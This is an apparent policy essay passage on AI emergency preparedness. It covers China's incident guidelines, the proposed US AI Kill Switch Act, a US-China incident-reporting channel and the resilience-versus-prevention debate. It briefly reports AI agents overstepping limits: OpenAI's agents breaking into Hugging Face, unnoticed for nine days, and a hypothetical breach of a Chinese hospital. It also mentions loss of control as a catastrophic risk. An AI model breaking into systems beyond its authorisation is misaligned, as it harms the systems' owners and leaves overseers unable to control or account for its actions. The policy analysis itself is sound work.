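China has gone furthest in including AI in its general emergency system. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reports that in April 2025 President Xi Jinping called for technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response for AI. Two months earlier, a new national emergency plan had listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidelines for companies that offer generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, and cover prevention, monitoring, response and recovery.

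The guidelines, more than a year old by December 2026, mostly concern ordinary security incidents and harmful content. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, published in June 2026, called China's preparations for catastrophic risks underdeveloped and urged regulators to require tests for such risks.

In the United States, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would give the government a clear legal power to do what it did to Anthropic through export controls. Companies would have to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their systems, and to cut off particular users or kinds of activity. After an incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown and fine a company up to $20 million a day for disobeying. According to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*, the response would depend on how severe the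 incident was, which would help avoid another shutdown of everything at once.

The bill's definition of an incident excludes internal tests, and the bill would miss other important cases too. According to Broadband Breakfast, it covers a system only if the system cost more than $100 million to train and its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A new model has no earnings from the previous year, so the government might lack this power in the model's first months, when surprises are most likely. A shutdown order also would not reach copies of published weights. On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, wanted Congress to pass it before the current session ends on 3 January.

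An AI incident can also cross borders. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, officials in Beijing might mistake the accident for an attack by the US government. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, neither of which defined an incident. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 11 November that the countries were still establishing the channel. No opening date had been announced by early December, so there was no public evidence of a working hotline.

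In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo points out that each government first needs a way to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments must then agree on how serious an incident has to be before one notifies the other. A channel between them could keep a crisis from escalating once the facts were known, but it can't make a company discover those facts sooner. OpenAI took nine days to realise that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and during that time Washington would have had nothing to tell Beijing.

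### Resilience and "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that resilience should be the main aim of AI policy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish what AI can do in a laboratory from how people use it. Companies have to build products around a new method, and customers then have to change how they work. Factory owners, for example, took decades to redesign their buildings and production lines to get the full benefit of electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which would give institutions time to adapt.

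They prefer measures that would do some good whatever happens, because they think nobody can estimate the probability of speculative catastrophes. They think that keeping powerful AI in a few hands is hard to enforce, concentrates power, and leaves society badly exposed if it fails even once. They would place most defences against misuse outside the model. For example, an AI model asked to write a marketing email often cannot detect whether the sender is a fraudster, but an email provider can still block a suspicious message when it arrives.

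The experience of 2026 partly supports them. AI helped defenders find flaws on a large scale, and attackers are known to have used only a tiny share of the flaws catalogued that year. But slow adoption can also favour attackers. A criminal can start using a new model the day it appears, while a hospital may need weeks to test and install a patch. The backlog of flaws in open-source software shows that defenders can have better tools and still lack the people to act on what they find.

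A more basic objection is that resilience fails when harm exceeds any capacity to recover. Suppose a country can treat 10,000 seriously ill people at once, and an outbreak begins with 100 such patients and doubles every week. Hospitals would be full after about 6.6 weeks. Doubling the number of beds would gain only one more week. If masks and ventilation lengthened the doubling time to two weeks, hospitals would have about 13 weeks. Some kinds of resilience are far more useful than others, but even the best could fail against a pathogen that spread widely before anyone noticed it. Leicht and Phillips-Robins call perfect resilience to pathogens nearly impossible. Resilience would offer even less protection against a loss of control that left nobody able to organise a recovery.

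Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that nobody knows the probability of a sudden and irreversible harm, but that does not mean the probability is low. A government can also combine restrictions with defences, as long as the restrictions do not weaken the defences.

The two approaches share many practical measures. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend early warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection, research on AI risks and help for defenders who want to use AI. Supporters of prevention want these too, and both sides have reason to support disease monitoring and faster software repair. They disagree mainly about restricting access. Narayanan and Kapoor see open models and competition as sources of resilience, while supporters of prevention would hold back a model that might enable an irreversible attack. Anthropic combined the two approaches when it released Mythos Preview, strengthening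 defenders with a tool it withheld from everyone else.
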